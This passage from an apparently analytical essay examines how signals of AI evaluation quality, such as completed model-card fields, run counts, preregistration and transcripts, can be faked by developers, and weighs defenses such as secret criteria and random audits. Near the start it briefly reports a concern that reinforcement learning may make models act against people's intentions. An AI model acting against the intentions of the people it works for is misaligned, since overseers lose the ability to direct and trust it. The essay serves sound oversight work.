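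A limit on loss could also backfire without any deception. Kaplan warns that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure and which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of ability, compared with 149 for o3, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit if a reasonable third party administers it. They would favor it much more if it also restricted companies' buildup of better algorithms they have not yet used.

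### What each signal costs to fake

A signal keeps working after everyone knows about it only if clearing the flag is easy for the developer of a sound evaluation and hard for the developer of a flawed one. Hardt and colleagues give an example from their experiment on spam in online reviews. A spammer can avoid detection by removing a link to malicious software, but then the message no longer serves its purpose.

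The table ranks some signals for AI evaluations from cheapest to most expensive to fake. The order is a judgment, not a measurement.

| Signal | How to fake it | What an honest version can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Completed field | Write a paragraph | A weak test, described in detail |
| Number of runs | Pay for more computing | An unsuitable test, repeated many times |
| Independent tester | Hire a lenient one or restrict its access | Problems outside the agreed scope |
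| Plan published before testing | Run the test in secret first, then publish the plan | A vague plan that fits any result |
| Full transcripts | Alter or remove records without leaving inconsistencies | Situations that nobody tested |

Dates can also be hard to fake when somebody else controls them. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model regularly solved easy problems added before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. A developer cannot change the date of a public contest, so success on problems published after the model's training is good evidence against memorization.

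Signals that are hard to fake are often hard for honest developers to provide too. Transcripts may contain private information or instructions for making weapons, and publishing the test questions can ruin the test for future models. A small company may not be able to afford an independent tester. If readers treat a missing signal as suspicious, they will flag some developers that left it out for lack of money or out of caution.

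Completed fields are the least reliable signal and the easiest to turn into publicity. In the AI Transparency Atlas, the sections on model details, intended use, inputs and outputs, and implementation make up 36% of the score. Without running any new safety tests, a developer that had left them blank could gain up to 36 points by describing its model's architecture, uses, length limits and hardware, then announce that its transparency had greatly improved.

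Eriksson and colleagues point out that companies already use benchmark scores in marketing. They also discuss "safetywashing", in which a company presents an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety. This is possible because many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability. A completeness score could mislead similarly if the public took it for a safety rating.

### When gaming does some good

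Some changes made to please a scorer are real improvements. A developer can't honestly fill in a field for results under alternative conditions without running the test under those conditions. An investigator who registers a trial only to satisfy a journal still creates a public plan that others can compare with the results. Such registration may partly explain why the sponsorship effect in Oostrom's drug trials shrank after 2005.

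The Jury and Contestant model leaves out the possibility that a change is a real improvement. Hardt and colleagues judge Jury by how well it classifies Contestant's original data, so every change counts as cosmetic. That is reasonable for unread books, but less so for a developer that runs a better test.

A reader can't tell from the flags alone which kind of change has happened. Suppose the developers of the same seven flawed evaluations fix the flaws when they fill in the field. The signal again flags 70 evaluations, seven of them flawed, so precision is still 10%. The two cases differ in the 130 evaluations that the signal doesn't flag.

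| | Seven fill in the field only | Seven also fix the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed evaluations in total | 20 | 13 |
| Precision of the flag | 10% | 10% |
| Lift | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Flawed among the unflagged | 13 of 130 (10%) | 6 of 130 (5%) |

If developers really improve their tests, the signal loses some precision because there are fewer flaws left to find. A reader who saw only the fall in precision might wrongly conclude that the developers had cheated. Checking some unflagged evaluations would help, but 20 random checks would find about two flaws if developers had cheated and about one if they had improved their tests, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart. Reviewers would need to check most of the 130 unflagged evaluations or combine results over several years.

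The argument that gaming is welcome is therefore strongest for signals that developers can improve only by doing new work, such as testing under more conditions, and weakest for those they can improve just by adding text. The argument also holds only if the work is useful. A developer might neglect an important test that doesn't count toward its score and spend a month documenting minor ones that do.

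### Secret rules, new rules and random checks

The most obvious defense is to keep the criteria secret. Hardt and colleagues say this is common in credit scoring but not robust, because information leaks and outsiders can learn the rule from its results. AI developers could work out the criteria quickly, since a few companies publish most of the important system cards and would notice which ones were checked.

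Secrecy is also unfair. A developer can't correct a mistake in a record it can't see, and mistakes are common when software collects the data, as the wrongly matched names on Evaluation Cards showed. Companies with good contacts may also find out the rule before others do. The Chatbot Arena dispute was partly about this. Singh and colleagues thought only some companies knew they could test many versions privately, while LMArena said the policy was open to everyone. Hardt and colleagues accept, however, that accurate classification may sometimes require secrecy.

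Another option is to publish the rule but make it stricter. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a true score of 50 or more should pass. If people can raise their scores by at most about two points, a published cutoff of 50 lets some people pass who shouldn't, but a cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly. However, people with true scores between 50 and 52 then have to inflate their scores to pass, even though they already deserve to. This defense also doesn't work for a field that is either blank or filled in, because there is no higher cutoff.

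Changing the criteria periodically works better against easy tricks. Larsen and colleagues hope companies would amend a limit on pretraining loss as people found ways around it. But frequent changes make it hard to compare one year with the next, as happened when Evaluation Cards changed its reproducibility rule. New rules also favor large companies that can afford staff to follow them. One compromise is to publish a long list of criteria and draw a few at random after each batch of cards comes out. Developers would know what might count but would have to satisfy the whole list to be safe.

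Random checks are the fairest defense because the rule can be completely public. They test whether a signal works and also reduce the reward for gaming it. Suppose a reader has time to check 20 of the original 200 evaluations. If all 20 checks go to the 77 flagged evaluations, each of those has a 26% chance of being checked, and the others have none. If the reader moves five checks to randomly chosen unflagged evaluations, the chances become 19% for flagged evaluations and 4% for unflagged ones. Clearing a flag then lowers the chance of a check by 15 percentage points instead of 26, so a developer gains about 40% less from it.

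The drawback is that the reader finds an average of 3.0 flaws instead of 3.6. Once seven developers have filled in the blank field without fixing anything, that drawback disappears, because 10% of the evaluations in each group are flawed.

For random checks to work, developers would have to open their records for any evaluation selected, either by agreeing in advance or because the law requires it. Otherwise, a developer could fill in every field of a published card and still refuse to release transcripts or give access to the model, and the checker could do little more than reread the card.
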